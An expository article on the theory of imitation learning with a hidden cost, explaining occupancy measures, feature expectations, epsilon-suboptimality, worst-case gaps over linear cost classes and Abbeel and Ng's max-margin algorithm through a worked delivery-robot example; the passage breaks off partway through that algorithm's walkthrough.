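# Imitation Learning with an Unknown True Cost: What It Means to Be ε-Suboptimal

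## Learning from an expert without seeing the cost

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from an expert's behaviour. The expert may be a human driver, an older controller that already works, or a large language model whose outputs a smaller model has to reproduce. In reinforcement learning, the best-known alternative, the program receives a numerical reward or cost after every action and changes its behaviour to improve the total. In imitation learning, a reward or cost still determines which behaviour is good, but the learner never observes it. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) describes the aim as good performance under an objective function that the learner does not know.

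People usually leave the score unstated because they cannot write it down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car in front, stays off the kerb and well clear of pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. A reward function for driving would need an exact weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not trust themselves to supply the weights. Engineers facing this problem tend to adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a robot minimising a badly written cost may exploit it in ways the designer never wanted. Demonstrating the task is often easier than writing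 a cost for it, and sometimes safer.

Nobody can compute the learner's total cost, because the cost function doesn't appear in the data. Theorists instead prove that the learner's total cost under this function exceeds the expert's by at most some small number ε, and they call such a learner ε-suboptimal.

### States, actions and total cost

Suppose a robot delivers parcels along the pavements of a town. At each step it is in a state s (its position, the parcels on board, the people nearby) and takes an action a, such as moving forward or waiting. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This model is called a Markov decision process because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The first state is drawn from a fixed distribution ν₀. A policy π assigns a probability to each available action in every state. The expert's policy is π_E.

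A cost function c assigns a number c(s, a) to every state-action pair, and lower is better. In *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*, Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024) let these numbers range from −1 to 1 and write c_true for the hidden cost used to judge a policy. Many papers use rewards instead, which are costs with the sign flipped.

Costs add up over time, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less: a cost at step h counts γ^h times its face value. The expected total cost of a policy π under a cost c is therefore

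J(π; c) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the expectation averages over the starting state, the policy's random choices and the random transitions.

One can also read γ as the chance that the task continues for another step. Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher read it this way when they describe the expert's data, in which each recorded run has a random length. With γ = 0.9, the average run lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps. This average, 1/(1 − γ), is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of steps that matter. It also limits the discounted total cost, which can't exceed 10 in size here if no single cost exceeds 1 in size. Other work, including Swamy's thesis, drops the discount and fixes the number of steps at H, which then plays much the same role as the effective horizon.

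The proofs repeatedly use two variants of the total. The value function V^π(s; c) is the expected total cost of following π from state s onwards. The action-value function Q^π(s, a; c) is the same total when the first action is a and later actions follow π.

### From a sum over time to a sum over places

Written this way, the total is a sum over time steps. Proofs go more smoothly when it is a sum over state-action pairs, and the occupancy measure makes the conversion. For a policy π it is

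d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_h γ^h Pr(s_h = s, a_h = a),

with h running over 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is the discounted fraction of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. The factor 1 − γ makes the fractions sum to one, because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the robot waits at its depot on the very first step and never again. That pair then has an occupancy of 0.1. If the single wait came ten steps later, its occupancy would be about 0.035.

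The link to total cost takes three lines. The expected cost at step h is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of being at that pair times its cost. Substituting this into the total and swapping the order of the two sums, which is legitimate because costs are bounded and γ is below 1, gives

J(π; c) = Σ_h γ^h Σ_{s,a} Pr(s_h = s, a_h = a) c(s, a)

= Σ_{s,a} c(s, a) Σ_h γ^h Pr(s_h = s, a_h = a)

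= ⟨c, d^π⟩ / (1 − γ).

The angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add", so ⟨c, d^π⟩ is the average cost per step, and the total cost is that average times the effective horizon. The gap between a learner and the expert is then ⟨c, d^π − d^{π_E}⟩ / (1 − γ). The cost and the behaviour are separate factors here. A learner can learn a lot about d^π by running π, and about d^{π_E} by studying the demonstrations, without knowing c.

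### Features and feature expectations

A town has far too many state-action pairs for anyone to list their occupancies. The usual remedy is to describe each pair by a short list of k numbers, its features, written φ(s, a). Abbeel and Ng suggested, for driving, features that record whether the car has just hit another or whether it is in the middle lane. The feature expectations of a policy are the averages of these numbers under its occupancy measure:

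μ(π) = Σ_{s,a} d^π(s, a) φ(s, a).

If the cost is a weighted sum of the features, c(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), then the average cost per step is w · μ(π) and the total is w · μ(π) / (1 − γ). So for a fixed w, the k feature expectations in μ(π) determine a policy's total cost, however large the town is. Two robots can take quite different streets and still have the same total cost if their feature expectations match.

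Abbeel and Ng left out the factor 1 − γ, so their feature expectations are discounted sums, larger than the averages above by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Cevher (2025), in *Lecture 7*, uses the averages, which have the advantage of staying in the same range as the features.

One can estimate μ(π_E) from demonstrations by adding up the discounted features in each recorded run, averaging over the runs, and multiplying by 1 − γ. Recordings are finite, but Abbeel and Ng note that cutting each one off after log_γ(ε(1 − γ)) steps changes the discounted sum by at most ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, 44 steps are enough. The calculation uses no costs, and it may not need the expert's actions either. Cevher gives the example of a video that shows how a car moves but not what its driver does.

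### What the learner may see and do

The learner normally starts with demonstrations, which are trajectories of the states the expert met and the actions it took. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines the dataset as state-action pairs without the reward. The expert need not be optimal. Abbeel and Ng assume only that it tries to optimise the hidden reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

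Settings differ in what the learner may do besides study the expert's demonstrations, and these differences greatly affect what anyone can prove. In the offline setting, the learner has only a fixed set of demonstrations and must produce a policy without ever trying one out. For the delivery robot, the demonstrations might be a log of one human courier's rounds.

In a second setting, the learner can act in the environment. The robot can drive around the town under policies it chooses and see which states result, but it receives no cost signal and cannot consult the courier. Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher observe that most applied imitation learning works under these conditions, and that theorists had given them little attention. Some methods instead assume that the learner already knows the transition probabilities, so the robot does not need to drive around to learn them.

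In the most permissive of the three settings, the learner can also query the expert. In the version formalised by Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, the learner picks a policy, runs it, and may ask at each state which action the expert would take there. It never sees the costs. The standard algorithm is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which runs the current policy, has the expert label the states that came up, adds those labels to the data and retrains. The courier would have to follow the robot, or review its footage, and say at each corner what she would have done. That labour is the setting's main drawback, and Cevher's comparison of methods marks the queries as expensive.

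In some related problems, the learner has more information about the cost. Viano, Moulin and colleagues mention algorithms that observe the expert's value at each state and action, and others that observe the reward and also consult an expert. The cost is not fully hidden in either case.

### Copying actions and learning a cost

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them, which is called behavioural cloning. It fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the expert's action there as the correct output. The fit minimises a surrogate loss, a measure of how badly the policy predicts the expert's actions, without using the true cost. Cevher's early example is ALVINN, a 1989 neural network that steered a vehicle along a road. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) still calls behavioural cloning the dominant paradigm for learning from demonstrations.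 Its familiar weakness is that a small mistake can lead the learner into states the expert never visited, where it has no expert actions to copy.

The other approach is to infer what the expert was trying to achieve. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the contrast as one between "how" an expert solves a task and "why" it behaves as it does. An algorithm of the second kind constructs a learned cost, also known as a surrogate cost, finds a policy that does well under it, compares that policy with the expert, and revises the cost. Recovering a cost or reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at junctions the expert never reached. A learned cost could capture a preference for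 roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies anywhere in the city. However, many different costs fit the same behaviour. A cost of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Abbeel and Ng therefore claimed only that their algorithm's policy performs about as well as the expert under the expert's reward, not that the algorithm recovers that reward.

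### A delivery robot with two features

Suppose the delivery robot's cost depends on two features, travel time and near-collisions with pedestrians, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Their weights in the true cost are 0.6 and 0.4, but the learner does not know these weights. The discount factor is 0.9, so totals are ten times the per-step averages. Besides the expert, there are three candidate policies, A, B and C.

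| Policy | Travel time | Near-collisions | True cost per step | Total true cost | Cost per step with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

For instance, the expert's true cost per step is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. Policy A is as careful as the expert but slower. Policy B saves time by passing close to people, but its near-collisions outweigh that saving, and its true cost per step is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Policy C is faster and safer than the expert, so the expert in this example is not optimal.

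Suppose the learner chooses a cost with weights (1, 0), which counts travel time and ignores near-collisions. B's learned cost is 0.4 per step, 0.1 lower than the expert's 0.5, but its true cost is 0.1 higher than the expert's per step, or 1.0 higher in total. B and C also have the same learned cost, although B's true cost is 0.2 higher per step.

Weights less lopsided than (1, 0) can also mislead the learner. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, B looks better than the expert whenever travel time has a weight above 0.8, and the two tie at 0.44 when that weight is exactly 0.8. The learner can't rule out such weights by arguing that an expert who held them would have behaved differently, because the same argument would rule out the true weights. C beats the expert on both features, so the expert is not optimal under any non-negative weights except (0, 0).

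## What ε-suboptimal means when the cost is hidden

In the delivery example, policy A has a total true cost of 4.4 and the expert has 3.8, so A is worse by 0.6. An engineer who set the tolerance ε at 1 would accept A, and one who set it at 0.5 would reject it. Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher turn this comparison into a definition. They call an algorithm 𝒜 ε-suboptimal if the policy π that it outputs satisfies

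E_𝒜 E_{s₀∼ν₀} [ V^π(s₀; c_true) − V^{π_E}(s₀; c_true) ] ≤ ε.

The inner expectation averages over the starting state, which turns the two value functions into the total costs J(π; c_true) and J(π_E; c_true). The outer expectation averages over the randomness of the algorithm, since two training runs can end in different policies. That randomness includes the demonstrations, because the paper's proofs allow for a small chance that the recorded runs are an unlucky sample of what the expert does. Written with total costs, the condition is

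E_𝒜[ J(π; c_true) ] − J(π_E; c_true) ≤ ε.

The difference is the learner's cost minus the expert's. The paper's high-probability theorem for discounted problems reverses this order, which for costs would limit how far the learner may beat the expert. The paper's definition and regret formula both use the order given here.

### The expert's cost is the zero point

The condition is one-sided, so an algorithm can beat the expert by any amount and still be ε-suboptimal, though it doesn't have to beat the expert. Policy C, for example, has a total cost of 2.8, so its gap is −1.0 and it meets the condition for every ε ≥ 0.

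The name is slightly misleading, because the formula compares the learner with the expert, who may not be optimal. If a courier takes needlessly long rounds, a robot that wastes as much time as she does has a gap of zero. A gap of zero means flawless deliveries only if the courier's own deliveries are flawless. To tell how good the learner is, someone therefore needs to know how good the expert was as well as ε.

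### One policy has to serve every possible cost

The definition uses a single cost, c_true, which the learner doesn't know. The learner's inputs are demonstrations and perhaps observed transitions, and neither depends on the cost. Suppose two costs are possible in the same town with the same courier. The learner receives the same data under either cost, so it outputs the same policy (or the same distribution over policies). To be ε-suboptimal whichever cost is the true one, that output must do well under both.

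Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, make this requirement explicit. They assume that c_true belongs to a class C of possible costs, and they look for a policy π with J(π; c) ≤ J(π_E; c) for all c in C. Success under the true cost follows, because the true cost is one of those in C. To measure how far a policy is from this goal, they use its worst-case gap,

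δ_C(π, π_E) = sup_{c∈C} [ J(π; c) − J(π_E; c) ],

where "sup" stands for the largest value over the class. If the worst-case gap is at most ε, the gap under the true cost is at most ε too, whichever cost in C turns out to be the true one.

For the delivery robot, let C contain every cost whose two weights are non-negative and sum to one. With γ = 0.9, the total costs of the three policies compare with the expert's as follows.

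| Policy | Gap under the true weights (0.6, 0.4) | Least favourable weights | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | (0, 1) | 4.0 |
| C | −1.0 | all the same | −1.0 |

A learner with accurate feature expectations can compute the last column without the true weights. It could guarantee ε = 1.0 for policy A, although the actual gap is only 0.6. For policy B it could guarantee no better than ε = 4.0, because its information doesn't rule out a true cost that depends only on near-collisions.

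Because the learner can't see the true cost, it needs a single policy that does as well as the expert under every cost. Reversing the quantifiers gives a weaker statement, that for every cost some policy does as well as the expert. This is true but doesn't help the learner, since the policy may change with the cost. The expert's own policy always satisfies the stronger statement because its gap is zero under any cost. The learner can therefore aim at a target that doesn't depend on c_true.

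The class must also limit the size of its costs. If C contained every multiple of each cost, multiplying the true cost by 1,000 would turn A's gap of 0.6 into 600. No finite ε would then cover any policy even slightly worse than the expert. Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher avoid this by keeping costs between −1 and 1 and capping the length of the weight vector at 1.

Whether an algorithm is ε-suboptimal also depends on whether one averages before or after taking the worst case over costs. Suppose that training ends, with equal probability, in a hasty policy with feature expectations (0.4, 0.3) or a cautious one with (0.6, 0.1). Their average is (0.5, 0.2), the same as the expert's, so the average gap is zero under every cost in C. If one averages first, the algorithm is ε-suboptimal even for ε = 0. But each policy has a worst-case gap of 1.0, which occurs for the hasty one when only near-collisions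 count and for the cautious one when only travel time counts. Bounding the expected worst-case gap is therefore a stronger guarantee than bounding the expected gap under each cost. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) defines its criterion for a given policy by averaging over starting states and then taking the maximum over the reward class.

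### What an average leaves open

An algorithm can be ε-suboptimal on average and still occasionally fail badly. For example, 95% of training runs might produce a robot that exactly matches the expert, while 5% produce one that is as slow and as dangerous as possible at every step. The bad robot's total cost is 10, which is 6.2 above the expert's. The average gap is 0.05 × 6.2 = 0.31, so the algorithm is ε-suboptimal on average for ε = 0.5.

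Viano, Moulin and colleagues use a version that limits how often this can happen. They measure performance by expected total reward, or return, so the expert comes first in the subtraction. The learner must output a policy π_out such that

J(π_E) − J(π_out) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm above would fail, because one training run in twenty exceeds the tolerance. However, δ covers only bad luck in training, and J is still an average over starting states and everything that happens during a delivery. A robot whose total cost is 3.7 on 99% of its rounds and 10 on the remaining 1% averages about 3.76, so it counts as better than the expert, who averages 3.8, whatever δ is. Someone who cares about the rare bad round has to put a heavy enough cost on it or state a separate limit.

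Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher prove in a short lemma that a high-probability bound on the gap implies a bound on its average, as long as the gap can't be arbitrarily large. Suppose the gap exceeds μ with probability at most δ and never exceeds X_max. In the worst case, it equals μ with probability 1 − δ and X_max with probability δ, so the average is at most μ + δ(X_max − μ). With costs between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, totals lie between −10 and 10, so X_max is 20. Taking μ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 gives an average of at most 0.695. Shrinking the extra 0.195 takes few additional demonstrations, because the number in their theorem grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

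Turning a bound on the average gap into one that holds with high probability is harder, because good training runs can cancel bad ones in the average. In the example of the hasty and cautious policies, the average gap under the true weights is zero, but half of all training runs end in the cautious policy, which is 0.2 worse than the expert. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) treats the case where the expert is optimal. No policy can then beat the expert, so the gap is never negative and this cancellation can't occur. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 100 times its average with probability at most 1%. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.5 with 99% probability this way, the average gap must be at most 0.005.

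### How large is ε?

How strict a given ε is depends on how long the task lasts. Policy A's cost averages 0.06 more per step than the expert's, which adds up to 0.6 over an effective horizon of 10. If γ were 0.99, the effective horizon would be 100, and the same per-step gap would add up to 6. Keeping the total gap to 0.6 would then require a policy within 0.006 of the expert per step. The ε values in two theorems can therefore be compared only if the theorems use the same horizon and the same range of costs.

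Viano, Moulin and colleagues separate these two effects. They assume that the total reward of any run of H steps lies between 0 and Q_max. If every step can earn up to 1, Q_max may be as large as H. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, as in some reasoning tasks for language models, Q_max can stay at 1 however long the answer is. In a task of 100 steps, ε = 0.1 is a thousandth of the possible range when Q_max is 100 and a tenth when Q_max is 1. In the second case, a learner whose expert answers 90% of questions correctly may answer only 80% correctly.

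The symbol ε can cause confusion because it can also mean an error in fitting the policy. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* uses it this way. It calls the difference between expert and learner the "imitation gap" and bounds it by a quantity of order T²ε in a task of T steps. The gap can be far larger than ε. For example, a fitting error of 0.001 over 100 steps gives T²ε = 10, before any constants.

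### The same promise from less data

The same inequality can apply when the learner receives different data. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) studies a learner that receives only reward features from the expert. Like the driving video mentioned earlier, the recordings need not show the expert's actions. The learner can also act in the environment, and it must output an ε-suboptimal policy in the sense of Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher, with rewards in place of costs.

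Moulin and colleagues prove that an algorithm can do this with numbers of expert samples and interactive episodes that each grow as 1/ε², so halving ε requires roughly four times as many of each. They also prove that the learner needs both. Even with unlimited footage showing that the expert spends most of its time in a good state, the robot has to try out actions if the footage doesn't show which one leads there. Purely offline learning is therefore impossible in this setting, although it is possible when the recordings include actions.

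The argument that expert samples are needed uses an example with two states, one good and one bad, where an optimal expert spends about 1/2 + ε of its time in the good one. Even a learner that can explore without limit must work out from recordings of the expert which state is good. This is like telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one, which takes on the order of 1/ε² observations.

### Outputting a policy at random

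Many of these algorithms train by producing a long sequence of policies π¹, …, π^K and then output one of them at random, each with probability 1/K. Ordinary reinforcement learning could test the candidates and keep the best, but an imitation learner can't rank them by a cost it never sees. The last policy in the sequence isn't a safe choice either, because the proofs bound only the sum of the gaps along the way. This sum is the cumulative regret,

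Regret(K) = Σ_k [ J(π^k; c_true) − J(π_E; c_true) ],

with k running from 1 to K. A policy drawn uniformly from the sequence has an expected gap of Regret(K)/K, simply because that is the average of the K gaps. Researchers call this step an online-to-batch conversion.

The average gap shrinks toward zero if the regret grows more slowly than the number of iterations, K. For the discounted setting, Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher prove that the regret grows at most like K^{3/4}, so the average gap shrinks at least as fast as K^{−1/4}. Under this bound, halving ε takes 16 times as many iterations. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, they prove a regret bound of order √K, under which halving ε takes four times as many. Neither result requires identifying which of the learner's policies was good.

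An owner can either draw one policy and install it permanently or draw a new one before each round of deliveries. The expected cost per round is the same, but the risk differs. If the sequence alternated between the hasty and the cautious policy, drawing a new one each round would average out to the expert's feature expectations over many rounds. A single draw would leave her with one of the two for as long as the robot runs.

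One can also merge the sequence into a single policy. Averaging the K action probabilities in each state generally isn't enough, because a policy that visits a state often should count for more there than one that rarely does. Viano, Moulin and colleagues avoid this problem by training one time step after another. The finished policies for the earlier steps determine the distribution of states at step h, so it is the same for all candidates for that step, and a plain average of their action probabilities is correct. But the learner has to store a separate policy for every step.

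### Four things the definition does not promise

A policy is ε-optimal if its total cost is at most ε above the lowest that any policy can achieve, which we can write as J*. The relation to the expert is simple arithmetic:

J(π) − J* = [ J(π) − J(π_E) ] + [ J(π_E) − J* ].

An imitation guarantee bounds the first bracket, and the second is the expert's gap to the optimum. If policy C were the best available, A would be 1.6 from optimal, with 0.6 from its gap to the expert and 1.0 from the expert's gap to C. A policy's gap to the expert equals its gap to the optimum only if the expert is optimal. Moulin and colleagues also prove an ε-optimality result, but for a reinforcement learner that observes its rewards.

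Regret depends on every policy used during training, whereas ε-suboptimality depends only on the final one. A robot could block pavements and bump into people for its first hundred training rounds, and its algorithm could still be ε-suboptimal. If the robot trains among real pedestrians, an engineer would also want a limit on the regret or on the damage in each round.

Similar behaviour is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary. With costs between −1 and 1, the gap is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures, divided by 1 − γ. A robot that spends its time in nearly the same places as the expert and does nearly the same things there therefore has nearly the same total cost, whatever the cost function is. But a robot can also match the expert's cost by taking a different street that is equally quick and safe. In an experiment by Viano, Moulin and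 colleagues, the learner matched the expert's return without coming to behave like the expert.

A small gap also doesn't mean that the learner has found the true cost, as Abbeel and Ng acknowledged. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward function" in their algorithm as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies tried so far. The algorithm then searches for a policy that this classifier would label as the expert. Such a classifier can work in training without reflecting what the expert cares about.

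### Why the yardstick is the expert and not the optimum

A guarantee that the policy is close to the best possible one would be more useful, but no algorithm can provide it from demonstrations without further assumptions about the expert. A problem with one decision is enough to prove this.

The robot reaches a fork and goes left or right, after which the task ends. The expert tosses a fair coin. In world 1, going left costs 0 and going right costs 1. In world 2 the costs are the other way round. The proof compares what a learner can achieve in the two worlds:

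1. The expert behaves identically in both worlds, so the demonstrations have the same distribution in both. More demonstrations only confirm that the expert tosses a fair coin. Questions to the expert yield more coin tosses, and trial runs reveal no costs.

2. Any algorithm therefore has the same probability p of going left in both worlds, counting the randomness of its training as well as that of its final policy.

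3. Its expected cost is 1 − p in world 1 and p in world 2. The best policy costs 0 in either world, so these are also its distances from optimal.

4. The two distances add up to 1. At least one of them is 1/2 or more.

So every learner is at least 1/2 from optimal in one of the two worlds. The expert's expected cost is 1/2 in both, so a learner that also tosses a fair coin has a gap of zero in both without knowing the cost. No amount of data would let a learner approach the optimum in both worlds. If the robot came back to the same fork at every step with γ = 0.9, the costs and gaps would be ten times larger, and the unavoidable distance from optimal would be 5.

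Assuming a linear cost doesn't help. If the fork has two known features, one that equals 1 for going left and one that equals 1 for going right, then the costs in the two worlds are both weighted sums of these features, with weights (0, 1) and (1, 0).

Step 4 is a small case of a standard method for proving lower bounds. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses the general form, which relies on the fact that an algorithm's worst expected result over a set of worlds is at least as bad as its average over them. To show that every algorithm fails in some world, it is enough to find a distribution over worlds on which every algorithm does badly on average. At the fork, giving each world probability 1/2 makes the average distance from optimal (1 − p)/2 + p/2 = 1/2, whatever p is. The paper instead bounds the gap to the expert. Its worlds are difficult because the demonstrations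 happen to miss some states, where the learner has no information about the expert's choice or what each action would lead to. More demonstrations make such states rarer. At the fork, more demonstrations would not help, because they already cover every state and still lack the information the learner needs.

A real expert would probably not toss a coin between a good action and a bad one. If the learner could assume that the expert is optimal, the coin tosses would show that both actions cost the same, which would rule out both worlds. The proof therefore applies only where the expert may be far from optimal. If the learner can assume only that the expert is within η of the optimum, an ε-suboptimal learner is within ε + η of it. If the learner knew only that the expert chooses the better action more often than not, then with enough data it could do better than the expert at forks like this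 one by always taking the expert's more frequent choice. Any such improvement depends on an assumption about how the expert's behaviour relates to the hidden cost, which the learner can't infer from the recorded actions alone.

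## Assuming the true cost is a weighted sum of known features

An engineer who wants one policy to do well under every possible cost has to decide which costs are possible. Most proofs admit every weighted sum of a fixed list of features, as long as the weights are not too large:

c_true = Φ w_true, with ‖w_true‖₂ ≤ 1.

Φ is a table with one row per state-action pair and one column per feature, so the row for (s, a) is the feature vector φ(s, a). The vector w_true holds one weight for each of the k features, and ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of a weight vector w, √(w₁² + … + w_k²). The learner is given Φ and the limit on the weights, but not the weights themselves. In the delivery example, the robot is given the only two features that matter, travel time and near-collisions, and a way to measure each, but not their weights, 0.6 and 0.4.

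A cost is realisable in a class if the class contains it, so the assumption is that the true cost is realisable in the class of bounded linear costs. Abbeel and Ng built their 2004 algorithm on this assumption, and it is still common. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) notes that the literature often adopts their formalism. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) uses linear rewards for the more demanding goal of matching the whole distribution of the expert's returns, not just the average, for any weights.

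### How much the assumption rules out

The cost has to be linear in the features, but the features can be any functions of the state and action. If the harm from a collision grows with the square of the robot's speed, squared speed can be a feature. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) defends the assumption with two arguments. The first is that a true cost usually depends on a few key properties whose relative importance nobody can state. The second is that an algorithm can learn complex features from raw observations without supervision. This argument is weaker, because features that summarise camera images well may not include the one the expert cares about.

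Feature lists range from a few hand-written features to one feature per state-action pair. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator used 15 hand-written features: five for the car's lane or its position off the road, and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. Their grid experiment had 128 × 128 = 16,384 positions but only 64 features, one for each block of 16 × 16 cells. With one feature per state-action pair, each feature equals 1 at its own pair and 0 everywhere else. Every cost function is then a weighted sum of features, because each pair's weight is its cost, so the assumption always holds apart from the limit on the weights.

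This generality requires a feature for every state-action pair, so the grid, with its four actions, would need 65,536 features. A cost of 1 at every pair has a weight vector of length √65,536 = 256, far outside the unit ball. Dividing the cost by 256 makes it fit. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* that such rescaling loses no generality, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. However, it does change ε, since a guarantee of 0.5 on the rescaled cost is a guarantee of 128 on the original.

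The learner would also have to estimate how often the expert visits each pair. With N pairs and m independent draws from the expert's occupancy measure, the absolute errors in the estimated frequencies add up to at most √(N/m) on average. Reducing that bound to 0.1 on the grid takes about 6.6 million draws. A short feature list avoids this because the learner only has to estimate each feature's average over the expert's visits.

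### From feature expectations to a bound on the hidden gap

The worst-case gap δ_C(π, π_E) from the previous section, which Ho and colleagues define for any cost class C, bounds the true gap whenever the true cost is in C. For linear costs, two more steps turn it into a distance.

1. Write Δ = μ(π) − μ(π_E) for the difference in feature expectations. The gap under weights w is then w · Δ / (1 − γ).

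2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w · Δ ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖Δ‖₂, which is at most ‖Δ‖₂ for weights in the unit ball. The weights w = Δ/‖Δ‖₂ attain this value. Hence

δ_C(π, π_E) = ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖₂ / (1 − γ).

This formula lets us compute one distance between two lists of k numbers instead of checking infinitely many costs. If the bound is at most ε on average over training runs, the algorithm is ε-suboptimal.

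The bound depends on realisability, meaning that the true cost belongs to the assumed class. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that the guarantee disappears otherwise. Abbeel and Ng state that if the true cost is almost linear in the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the linear fit.

Papers differ in how they limit the weights. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which keeps costs between −1 and 1 when features lie between 0 and 1. The unit ball contains all such weight vectors, so the distance bound also holds for them. Gammelli and colleagues assume only that the weight vector's Euclidean length is at most 1, which allows costs as large as √k, because k equal weights of 1/√k add up to √k when every feature equals 1.

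### The unit ball and the simplex

The unit ball allows negative weights. A common alternative is the simplex, the set of non-negative weights that sum to one, which served as the cost class for the delivery robot in the previous section. Under the simplex, w · Δ is a weighted average of the differences in the individual features. An average can't exceed its largest entry, so

δ_C(π, π_E) = max_i Δ_i / (1 − γ).

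The mathematics is similar for both classes, and *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) treats them as variants that require similar reasoning. However, the robot's policies rank differently under the two classes.

| Policy | Difference from expert (time, near-collisions) | True gap | Worst-case gap, simplex | Worst-case gap, unit ball | Least favourable weights in the ball |
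|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | (1, 0) |
| B | (−0.1, 0.4) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | (−0.24, 0.97) |
| C | (−0.1, −0.1) | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.4 | (−0.71, −0.71) |

Under the simplex, policy C is 0.1 better than the expert per step, whatever the true weights are. Under the ball, it is 0.14 away from the expert per step, which counts as 1.4 worse in total. This is because the ball contains a cost (last column) that rewards the robot for being slow and for nearly hitting people, and C does less of both than the expert. A learner that minimises the ball's worst-case gap would therefore prefer A to C, although A's total true cost is 4.4 and C's is 2.8.

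More generally, the ball contains −w whenever it contains w, so its worst-case gap is never negative. The best possible gap is zero, which a policy achieves by matching the expert's feature expectations exactly. Using the ball, we therefore can't show that a learner beats the expert. The simplex makes this possible because it adds the assumption that more of any feature is never good. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, described in a later section, uses this assumption.

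An engineer may not know the sign of a feature's weight, such as whether customers would rather have their parcels left at the front door or the back. She can include that feature twice, once with each sign. Doing this for every feature turns the simplex into the set of weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, which is the class Abbeel and Ng assumed for the true reward. The worst-case gap over this set is the largest absolute difference in any one feature, divided by 1 − γ. For policy C the gap is 1.0, which is smaller than the ball's 1.4 but positive again.

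### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Matching feature expectations is harder than it sounds, because nobody can set them directly. A learner chooses actions, and its averages follow from how the environment responds. Abbeel and Ng solved the problem with a procedure that needs only a way to find the best policy for a given reward. In terms of costs, their max-margin algorithm works like this:

1. Pick any policy π⁰ and compute its feature expectations.

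2. Find weights w in the unit ball under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.

3. If t ≤ ε, stop.

4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the cheapest policy under the cost w · φ. Add it to the list, compute its feature expectations and return to step 2.

Step 2 chooses a candidate cost that would explain why the expert behaves differently from all the policies on the list. It uses the same calculation a support vector machine uses to separate two groups of points, here the expert and the listed policies. The value t is the distance, divided by 1 − γ, from the expert's feature expectations to the nearest weighted average of the listed policies' feature expectations.

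When the algorithm stops, every cost in the class has some policy on the list that costs at most ε more than the expert. This guarantee is weaker than having a single policy that works for every cost, because the right policy depends on the hidden cost. Abbeel and Ng give two ways to handle this. A person can pick a policy after inspecting at most k + 1 of them. Alternatively, the learner can find the weighted average of the policies' feature expectations that is closest to the expert's, then use those weights as probabilities to draw one policy at the start of each run and follow it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations equal that weighted average, so its worst-case gap is at most ε.

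We can illustrate each step with the delivery robot. Suppose reinforcement learning can return only policies A, B and C, and the algorithm starts with B.

- B is faster than the expert but has more near-collisions. The best separating weights are proportional to (−1, 4), which mainly penalise near-collisions. The margin is 4.1. The cheapest policy under these weights is C.

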